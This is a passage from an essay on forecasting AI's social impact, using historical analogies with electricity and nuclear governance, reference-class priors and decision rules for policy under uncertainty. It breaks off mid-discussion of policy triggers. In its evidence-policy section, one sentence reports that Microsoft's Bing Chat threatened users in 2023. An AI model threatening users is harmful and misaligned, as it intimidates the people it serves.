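One objection to MacIntyre's first premise is that a forecaster can predict when a capability will arrive, how fast it will improve or what it will cost without saying what invention will provide it. Nordhaus's estimates imply that the price of light fell by about 3% a year on average. Someone in 1850 could have forecast a continuing fall without any concept of a fluorescent lamp. Forecasters today extrapolate METR's time horizon without knowing which training methods will extend it.

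Such forecasts work only if the measure, like the price of a lumen-hour, doesn't depend on the invention. The forecaster also has to assume that the trend will continue, and a trend that depends on inventions may stop if nobody makes the next one. The 3% figure comes from looking back over two centuries and would have been much less obvious in 1850.

Even a perfect forecast of a capability can leave out most of its consequences. Someone in 1850 who knew exactly how cheap light would become would still not have known that companies would wire cities to supply it, or that the same wires would later power factory motors and refrigerators. The reply works for quantities that people can already define, but not for consequences that nobody can yet describe, which may be what makes a technology transformative.

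Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, even though they cannot predict what those possibilities will be. They expect carbon capture and storage to have unforeseen effects, because radical new technologies often have. An official in 1880 could have reserved some probability for important uses of electricity that nobody had yet described, but that would not have helped them decide which industries to prepare.

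## What historical analogies can and cannot show

An official in 1880 trying to predict what electricity would do could have compared it to gas, which had lit London's streets since the 1810s. Companies made gas at a central works, piped it under the streets and charged customers for what they burned. Electricity companies soon did much the same, partly because Thomas Edison had studied the gas business before he designed his first power stations. The comparison would have given the official a good idea of how companies would sell electric light, but it would not have helped the official predict radio.

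### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy has three steps.

1. A past case had features F and outcome O.
2. The new case also has features F.
3. Therefore the new case will probably have outcome O.

The conclusion of a historical analogy follows only if the feature the two cases share produced the outcome in the past case and no difference stops it from doing so in the new one. Gas companies tended to become local monopolies because a rival would have had to lay a second set of pipes to win half the customers. Electric cables were also expensive to lay twice, so a forecaster could have expected the same result. Gas lamps also poisoned people in their sleep when the flame went out. Electric lamps provided light too, but they didn't poison people this way because they didn't burn gas.

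A forecaster can put numbers on both conditions. Suppose she is 70% sure that F produced O in the past case and 60% sure that, if so, nothing will stop F from producing O in the new one. The probability that both conditions hold is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If either fails, O might still happen for other reasons, say with probability 20%. Her forecast for O is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 54%, which is only slightly better than even, although she found each step fairly convincing.

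To show that F produced O, she has to solve the causal problems described earlier, usually for a single case with no comparison group. She also needs to know a good deal about the new technology to show that nothing will block O, but she had hoped to use the analogy in place of that knowledge.

### Electric motors and the forty-year delay

The economist Paul David gave the best-known account of electricity's slow effect on industry in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He wrote it when people were asking why computers had not raised productivity. Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster.

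David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One large engine turned long shafts, belts carried the motion to the machines, and owners stacked them on several floors to keep them near the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. These gains took time because engineers had to learn how to design such factories, electricity had to become cheaper, and it seldom paid to abandon an old factory that still made money.

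David attributed about half of the faster productivity growth of the 1920s to the spread of motors, but his evidence was a statistical association. New limits on immigration also made labour scarcer that decade, which gave owners another reason to reorganise. The causal story is still fairly convincing because it explains both the delay and the later gains by changes that historians can find in the factories.

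Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when a technology improves fast. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In an August 2024 survey, now two years old, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

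One reply is that AI may speed its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign a factory. Suppose electricity's 40-year delay consisted of 15 years building power stations and lowering the price, 10 years learning to design electric factories and 15 years waiting for old factories to wear out. This division is invented, and in practice the stages overlapped. AI runs on networks and computers that firms already have, so the first stage might take 3 years. With AI's help the learning might also take 3, and firms might replace their old software within 5, which would cut the delay from 40 years to 11.

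If AI also needs new laws and the trust of patients or customers, and these take 10 years no matter how capable the AI is, the delay would be 21 years. The reply therefore shortens the forecast most in fields like programming, where firms can change their methods without permission, and least in fields like medicine. A forecaster who applies one delay to the whole economy will probably be wrong about both kinds of field.

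A forecaster who applies electricity's 40-year delay to AI has to decide when AI's delay began. Electricity's 40 years run from the first power stations, not from Michael Faraday's discovery of the generator's principle in 1831. Counted from the start of AI research as a field in 1956, the 40 years ended in 1996. Counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, they end in 2052, and counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, they end in 2062. The last two dates seem more reasonable, since firms in 1956 had nothing to adopt, but the forecaster can't tell from the history of electricity which is right.

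### Nuclear materials and AI chips

People who see AI as a danger more often compare it to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. A common proposal is to limit access to advanced computer chips, as governments limit access to enriched uranium and plutonium.

The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to test such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her example was the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. She called the features they share, such as motion and collision, the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of features they don't share, such as the balls' colours. The neutral analogy consists of features that physicists don't yet know to be shared or not, and these are the source of new predictions. Hesse also required the features within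 each case to be causally connected, which is the condition that F produced O.

The table applies her test to the claim that controlling chips would limit the spread of dangerous AI.

| Feature | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Every nuclear bomb needs one or the other | Developers train the leading models on very large numbers of chips | Positive |
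| Producers | Few countries have the plants | One Taiwanese company dominates production and relies on one Dutch company's machines | Positive for now |
| Detection | Radiation can give the material away | Chips give off no radiation | Negative |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it | Negative |
| Other uses | Mostly electricity, research and medicine | Much of the economy | Negative |
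| Substitutes | None for a bomb | Better training methods may reduce the number of chips needed | Neutral |

Some rows matter much more than others, so counting them would be a mistake. Copying is probably the most important difference. A country that steals one bomb still has to find material for the next, while a thief who copies a trained model can make any number of further copies. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. The comparison therefore supports restricting chips to limit who can train the most capable models, but gives little support for restricting them to contain a model that has already leaked.

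The detection row is less decisive than it looks. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verify nuclear arms treaties, thinks verification for AI could become no harder than what governments have managed before, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. His forecast depends on methods that governments still have to develop, so detection could remain an obstacle.

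Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison. They cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and expect other producers to catch up eventually. They also argue that even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. But this last difference partly supports the case for controls, because a country that gets a bomb five years late still gains that position, while one whose AI is always two years behind may be at a lasting disadvantage. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls gain time and say the question is how to use it.

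### Lessons from nuclear successes and failures

The works in Hatz's review also discuss the early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, so the review shows how researchers use the analogy but doesn't measure what share of them think it is sound. Many of the 43 works are critical of it. Several, for example, express doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could keep track of software.

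Hatz concludes that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology miss much of the analogy's value. Nuclear history can supply concepts for thinking about rivalry, help identify policies that won't work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. That seems right, but a loose analogy provides less evidence than a close one would.

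Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction". In the original, each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither attacks. In the new version, countries deter each other from trying to dominate through superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage the computing centres it would need. Unlike retaliation, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government must find the project and judge how close it is to success. The history of deterrence doesn't show that governments can do this, and the missile gap is a reason to doubt it.

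Warnings from history depend on knowing why something failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warn against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead. But Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A single failure isn't enough evidence to separate these explanations. If the two sides distrusted each other too much for any plan to succeed, a fairer one would have failed as well, and fair terms won't be enough to secure an agreement on AI.

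A difference between two cases can also make a lesson stronger. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, concludes from the Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project that a laboratory close to building powerful AI couldn't count on secrecy to give it time for safety research. The spies stole ideas and designs, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the material and build the bomb. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product, so an AI laboratory has even less reason to rely on secrecy.

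Successes are no easier to interpret. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American promises to defend allies may have helped, and some countries may never have wanted a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Copying the treaty's terms for AI would not create those conditions.

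Critics also often argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because Hiroshima convinced the world of the danger, while AI has had no comparable disaster. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finds this account too simple. Several people involved in the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the bomb's spread anyway, and the IAEA opened only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. A disaster may help, but governments that wait for one shouldn't expect it to produce an institution quickly.

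### The reference class problem

A forecaster with one past case can't tell how often F leads to O. She can reduce this problem by using a reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes a base rate, but she has to decide which cases belong in it.

The estimate Karnofsky summarised, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, comes from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson began with a fault in Laplace's rule. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years, which nobody familiar with ambitious research should have believed. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance. If that chance is 1/N and the next n years bring no success, then

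chance of success in the following year = 1/(N + n/v)

The number v controls how much the failures count. A small v makes the chance fall quickly, and Davidson mostly uses v = 1. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N = 2 and v = 1. With v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k years works out as

k/(N + n + k − 1)

If no existing system counts as AGI, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without it. Assuming a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year gives a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years. Assuming 1 in 50 gives 10/129, or 7.8%. The formula and the record of failure are the same in both forecasts, so the threefold difference comes from the assumed first-year chance.

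Davidson used four reference classes to help choose the first-year chance. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each class after 70 years of failure.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% or 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
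| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant class because proving a theorem is unlike building AGI. For the class that seems most relevant, Davidson lists 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. This list leaves out fields that tried and failed, and the cautious figure of 1/300 is meant to allow for that. For the third class, Davidson assumes just two past transformations. Forecasters often have to choose between many cases of doubtful relevance and a few that are closer.

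She could combine classes instead of choosing one. Suppose she gave the cautious and optimistic figures equal weight in 1956. The chance of 70 failures in a row was 81% (299/369) under the cautious figure and 41% (49/119) under the optimistic one, so by Bayes' rule she should now give the cautious figure about two-thirds of the weight. The combined ten-year forecast is then 4.4%, rather than the 5.2% given by equal weights. Davidson adjusts the weights in this way, but the starting weights remain a matter of judgement.

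The start date matters too, though less than one might expect. If serious attempts began only in 2000, when computing power roughly comparable to the brain's became affordable, there have been 26 failed years. The optimistic forecast then rises from 7.8% to 11.8%, but the cautious one rises only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. How a forecaster measures effort makes more difference. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power, because research and computing power were growing fast.

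One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, calls the method useless, arguing that AI research had no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by stating how long she would have expected the research to take. With v = 1, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, which is easier to argue about, though she still has to explain why 299 years is more reasonable than 49.

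Davidson noted in 2021 that the method's short-term forecasts were too high because it ignored how far the best AI systems then were from AGI. Systems have improved a great deal since, so evidence about them may now raise the forecast instead. The 2.6% figure leaves out that evidence, so it is not a finished forecast.

### How well people use analogies

Governments treat historical comparisons as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists case comparisons among the kinds of evidence that AI policy should use, along with modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. It therefore matters whether people who reason from past cases make better forecasts.

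Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested forecasting by analogy in a 2007 paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked them to forecast which of several listed decisions the parties had made. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to one of the listed decisions. Green and Armstrong then mechanically took the decision matched to the conflict each expert had rated most similar as that expert's forecast.

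Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for random guessing. Among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were right.

With roughly a hundred forecasts by each method, the 14-point gain is about twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because the forecasts covered only eight conflicts, and a method that suited two or three of them would have gained several points. The 60% is weaker evidence for the method, since experts who know more precedents may forecast better whatever method they use. Even so, asking people to write down several cases and rate them before seeing what the cases imply takes little effort and makes it harder to pick a precedent for its conclusion.

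The result may not carry over to transformative technologies. Pay disputes and takeovers happen every year, so an expert may know several close precedents and have worked on one, but industrial revolutions are too rare for anyone to have worked through several. Lists of precedents for AI also tend to contain the same few examples, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, so ten experts who consult them may provide little more evidence than one.

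Political leaders have often reasoned less carefully than Green and Armstrong's experts. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. He found that a comparison with Korea, where American troops had saved the South after the North invaded in 1950, was especially influential. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government, soldiers ready to fight and United Nations backing, while South Vietnam had none of these. These advantages had helped the United States succeed in Korea, so their absence in Vietnam should have counted heavily, but most of Ball's colleagues kept the analogy.

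It is hard to prove that an analogy caused a decision, because officials may choose a precedent to justify what they already want. Khong's best evidence is that officials used these comparisons in private as well as in public, and that the comparisons fit the details of their decisions. For example, China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and in Vietnam American leaders avoided a ground invasion of the North. But Khong's study covers only one set of decisions, chosen partly because the war went badly, and leaders may use analogies well in cases that get less study.

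In early 1976 a new swine flu killed a young American soldier, and officials compared it to the influenza of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government vaccinated about 40 million Americans. No epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports that some recipients had become paralysed. The bad outcome alone doesn't show that vaccination was a mistake, since even a small chance of another 1918 might have justified it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May criticise the officials' reasoning. They advise officials to list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to write down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing any lesson.

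### Disagreements about the shape of history

Some people reason from the whole history of technology rather than particular cases. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mainly on such views of history and only secondarily on facts about AI. They contrast "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

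The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis share much of the same data but disagree about whether technological progress as a whole will level off. Kurzweil thinks each technology levels off but a better one replaces it, so overall progress is exponential. Modis thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve. It is hard to tell from early data which view is right. On a standard S-curve with ceiling K, a quantity x grows at the relative rate r(1 − x/K). At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at 90% of the exponential rate r, so a small error in measuring the growth rate could hide the difference.

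A forecast also depends on the period studied. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden acceleration look unlikely. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and a model that extends this longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Neither period is obviously the right one. The longer record includes the industrial revolution, the kind of change being forecast, but its early figures are much less reliable.

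Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how a neural network works doesn't make someone an expert on centuries of economic growth, but they go too far in suggesting that evidence can't help. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded in 1909 that progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he presented this only as a rough illustration. Fisher and Severini report that use has reached about 92%. People who expect progress to accelerate and people who expect it to level off can both learn from these failed predictions.

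They also overstate what a transformationalist has to prove by saying that technology must keep growing exponentially. AI could follow an S-curve and still transform society if it levels off above the ability needed to do so. A chess program that stopped improving at twice the strength of the world champion would still beat the champion. Similarly, a minister planning for unemployment needs to know what work machines can do, but doesn't need to settle whether they are intelligent in the sense philosophers dispute.

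Falling research productivity is also ambiguous evidence for a slowdown. Economists have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a given amount of research produces less and less progress. Progress would still continue at its old pace if the amount of research doubled over the same period, which requires growth of about 5.5% a year. The number of human researchers may not grow that fast, but AI might supply the extra work. This part of the dispute over history therefore depends on technical facts about AI rather than helping to settle them.

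Fisher and Severini don't claim to have refuted the transformationalists. They consider the modest claim that transformation is probable easier to defend than the claim that it is inevitable. They also suspect that the expert surveys behind some modest forecasts mostly reached people who already took AGI seriously. That is a good reason to give the surveys less weight, but it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, because people can come to a true belief through enthusiasm.

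### When a technology sets the standard for its own success

Concept shift weakens analogies in a way that better data won't fix. An analogy relies on a claim about the outcome of a past case, and that claim is often a judgement such as "it saved people work" or "it kept the peace". If the technology changed the standard behind that judgement, people before and after it would disagree about whether the claim is true.

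Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators spread through American homes between the 1920s and the 1960s, but housewives without paid jobs spent slightly more time on housework. The sociologist Joann Vanek compared time diaries and found in 1974 that their housework rose from about 52 hours a week to about 55 over that period. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, in *More Work for Mother* (1983), explained this partly by rising standards, as people came to expect cleaner clothes and houses. Housewives had also taken over work that servants and commercial laundries used to do.

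Suppose a housewife in the 1960s could have kept house to the standard of the 1920s in 25 hours a week (an invented figure) instead of 52. The machines saved her 27 hours by that standard, but none by the standard of her neighbours, who would have thought such a house dirty. Someone who argues that AI will give office workers more free time, as appliances did for housewives, has to say which standard they are using. If AI makes it easy to write a ten-page report where a one-page note used to be enough, managers may start to regard the note as careless.

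The nuclear analogy has the same weakness. People who want to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI usually count deterrence as a success because the great powers have not fought each other directly since they acquired nuclear weapons. A strategist in 1938 would have welcomed that peace but would hardly have called a defence policy successful if it left every city open to destruction. Calling such a policy successful became common only after nuclear weapons changed what victory meant. If a plan for AI left each country able to wreck the others' computing centres, people would have to accept a similar standard to call it a success, and they may not want to.

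The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was partly a product of politics. Röhrlich argues that governments, lawyers and engineers drew it through long negotiations, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. Röhrlich is replying to critics of the analogy with AI, who often say that only nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind. The nuclear precedent therefore gives regulators no reason to give up if they can't find a natural line in AI.

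Forecasters can check an analogy for this problem as they would check a term whose meaning has shifted, by judging the old outcome by the standards of each date. David's account of the factories passes this test fairly well, because factory owners in 1890 and 1930 both wanted more goods from an hour's work. The appliance analogy fails because the standard for "clean" changed along with the machines. It can still support a forecast of how many hours people will work, but not a claim that they will feel they have saved time.

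## Choosing policy before the evidence settles

Governments have to choose a policy even when forecasters doubt every analogy and decline to give a number, because leaving a technology alone is also a policy, and it may do serious harm.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People face risk when they know the probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from many similar cases, as when an insurer has records of thousands of house fires. They face uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty, when the situation is too unusual for either method.

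Deep uncertainty exists when the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on the economic models used in climate policy, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the possibilities. Under the broader definition, a government is still deeply uncertain if ten experts each give it exact probabilities but their figures differ widely and it has no good reason to prefer any of them.

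Deep uncertainty doesn't justify picking the forecast one likes best. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but does nothing, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. People who say that nobody can forecast AGI should explain what prevents it. A forecaster who can't choose between 5% and 30% can still reject 0.1%, and that may be enough to choose a policy.

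### Acting too early and acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The engineers who designed email, for example, gave it no reliable way to check who had sent a message. They could have added one easily while only researchers used email. Once fraud and junk mail had made the problem clear, the people running mail systems all over the world had to cooperate to fix it.

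The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Its 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI's capabilities suddenly jumped. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. This is worse than just wasting money, because an ineffective measure that stays in place can block a better one.

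Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. This sometimes favours caution. A developer that has published a trained model for anyone to download can't take it back, while a government that has delayed publication by six months can still allow it. But the advice can count against regulation, since companies that have spent heavily on complying with a rule may lobby to keep it.

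The drawbacks of acting early are easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that a failure to prepare for a disaster is vivid and people can see who was responsible, but nobody can count the research projects that a bad rule discouraged. Compliance costs also favour large companies over start-ups. Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any precaution will look worthwhile if its supporters need only mention a possible catastrophe.

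### Whether to demand evidence first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. One of his reasons was that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. That year seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That standard is reasonable for a ban or a licensing scheme, which a government may find hard to repeal.

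Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence systematically leaves out some dangers. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost on its tenth in 1986. With a 7% chance of disaster on each flight, nine in a row would still succeed about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52), so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

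Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. This is a weaker argument, because a company would prefer delay whether or not its product was dangerous, and people with no financial stake can sincerely call for more research.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. When a danger is poorly understood, regulators may have reason to postpone a ban, but they should require labels sooner because labels supply some of the missing information. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation of AI, including registration of the most advanced models,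 independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Companies may never produce evidence of their products' dangers unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design fault can later sway a jury. A government that waits for evidence could therefore be waiting for documents that lawyers have advised engineers not to write.

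Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible compared with the risks. That seems right for registration, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff and secure access to the model, which small developers would find harder to afford than the large ones that have already promised such assessments. Critics also fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it could do so only by persuading policymakers, as evidence is meant to do.

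The two sides are closer than they seem. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 article, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". They could still disagree about how probable a serious harm must be before a government restricts what developers do. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to restrict developers unnecessarily, compared with failing to prevent the harm.

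### A choice between three policies

Suppose a government can act early, wait, or adopt a staged policy. Under the staged policy, it pays now for testing facilities and reporting rules, and adds strict limits only if AI changes society quickly. The table lists invented costs for each policy and, in the last column, its largest regret, which is explained below.

| Policy | Cost if change is slow | Cost if change is fast | Largest regret |
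|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Staged | 4 | 30 | 20 |

If p is the probability of fast change, the expected cost is 10 for acting early, 100p for waiting and 4 + 26p for the staged policy. Waiting is cheapest when p is below about 5.4% (4/74), the staged policy is cheapest between that and about 23% (6/26), and acting early is cheapest above 23%.

Forecasters who disagree may still agree on which policy to avoid. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance during the current US presidential term. Their periods and definitions differ, but suppose a government took 20% and 28% as rival estimates of p. Early action would cost 10 at either estimate, while the staged policy would cost 9.2 at 20% and 11.3 at 28%. Choosing the wrong one of these two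 would therefore add at most 1.3 to the cost, whereas waiting would cost 20 at the lower estimate and 28 at the higher.

The result also depends on the costs, which people may dispute more than the probability. If waiting cost 1,000 under fast change, it would be best only below a probability of 0.4%, but the boundary between the staged policy and early action would stay at 23%. A worse catastrophe is therefore a reason not to wait, but it is a reason to prefer early action to the staged policy only if the staged policy would also let more of the catastrophe happen. If early action cost 20 instead of 10, it would be best only above a probability of 62%.

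Some decision rules don't require probabilities. One is minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the best policy in the same circumstances. If change is fast, early action has the lowest cost, 10, so the regret is 90 for waiting and 20 for the staged policy. If change is slow, waiting has the lowest cost, 0, so the regret is 10 for early action and 4 for the staged policy. The rule chooses early action because its largest regret is 10, compared with 20 for the staged policy and 90 for waiting.

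Minimax regret favors early action whether the probability of fast change is 30% or one in a million, so it differs from the expected-cost answer at low probabilities. At 1%, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 1, while early action still costs 10. Minimax regret may suit a government with no idea of the probability, but it is wasteful for one with good reason to think fast change very unlikely. The max-min rule, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes, also favors early action here. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes max-min as often too conservative.

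Minimax regret is also odd in that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the government could also subsidise rapid adoption of AI, which would bring a gain of 15 if change is slow and cost 200 if it is fast. The largest regret from early action rises to 25, because if change is slow the government would have spent 10 and missed the gain of 15. The staged policy's largest regret is still 20, which is now the smallest of any option, so the staged policy becomes the minimax regret choice. The subsidy itself is ruled out because its largest regret is 190.

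The expected-cost method can also put a value on evidence. Suppose fast change has a 10% probability, so the staged policy is best at an expected cost of 6.6. The government could pass a reporting law that would raise an alarm with probability 0.8 if change will be fast and 0.1 if it will be slow. After an alarm, the probability of fast change would be 47% and the government would act early. Without an alarm, it would be 2.4% and the government would wait. The expected cost would fall to 0.17 × 10 + 0.02 × 100, or 3.7, so the law is worth passing if it costs less than 2.9. This supports Casper and colleagues, provided the alarm comes early enough for the government to act.

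### Robust decision making

Professionals often make critical decisions without calculating expected costs. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects their methods from many fields, including ways to make a system sturdier or quicker to react to surprises. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, organises this kind of thinking into steps.

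1. The people affected list their goals, the policies open to them and the facts they are unsure of, and analysts build a model that connects these.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions about the uncertain facts.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They look for changes that would protect a policy under those conditions, and calculate what the changes would cost in other futures.
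5. The people affected choose a policy, or go back to an earlier step with a new one.

RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's long-term plan, which relied on more groundwater and recycled water, against hundreds of combinations of assumptions. The plan became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Nobody could say how probable this combination was, but the agency could watch the balance between supply and demand, and invest more in efficiency and in capturing storm water if the balance worsened.

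A government would find the second step harder for AI. The water agency had a reasonable model of how rain becomes groundwater, but Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a model with validated parameters that connects AI's technical abilities to changes in society. In their computer runs, analysts would therefore mostly be exploring their own assumptions, though this can still help them see which assumptions a policy depends on.

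Another objection is that analysts introduce unstated probabilities when they choose which futures to include. Suppose waiting fails in every future with fast change. If 10 of the analysts' 100 futures have fast change, they will report that waiting fails in 10% of cases, and if 50 do, they will report 50%. Readers may take either figure for a probability. The objection also applies to Sarma and colleagues' advice that planners concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging rather than debate precise probabilities. Anyone who calls a scenario plausible has already judged that its probability is above some minimum, and two planners may use different minimums.

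The objection is right about counting futures. Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting the conditions under which a policy fails and how probable they would have to be to change the choice. In the cost example, the government needs to judge only whether the probability of fast change is below 5.4%, above 23% or in between. People can then argue about that judgement openly. This approach still gives no weight to futures that nobody has thought of.

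### Pairing an observation with an action

A staged policy needs a trigger, which is an observation specified in advance that starts a stated action. Suppose an independent laboratory gives each new AI model 20 attempts to break into a realistic copy of a hospital's computer system. If at least 10 succeed, the health ministry must order hospitals to install stronger protection within 60 days. This rule specifies who measures, what result counts, who must act and by when.

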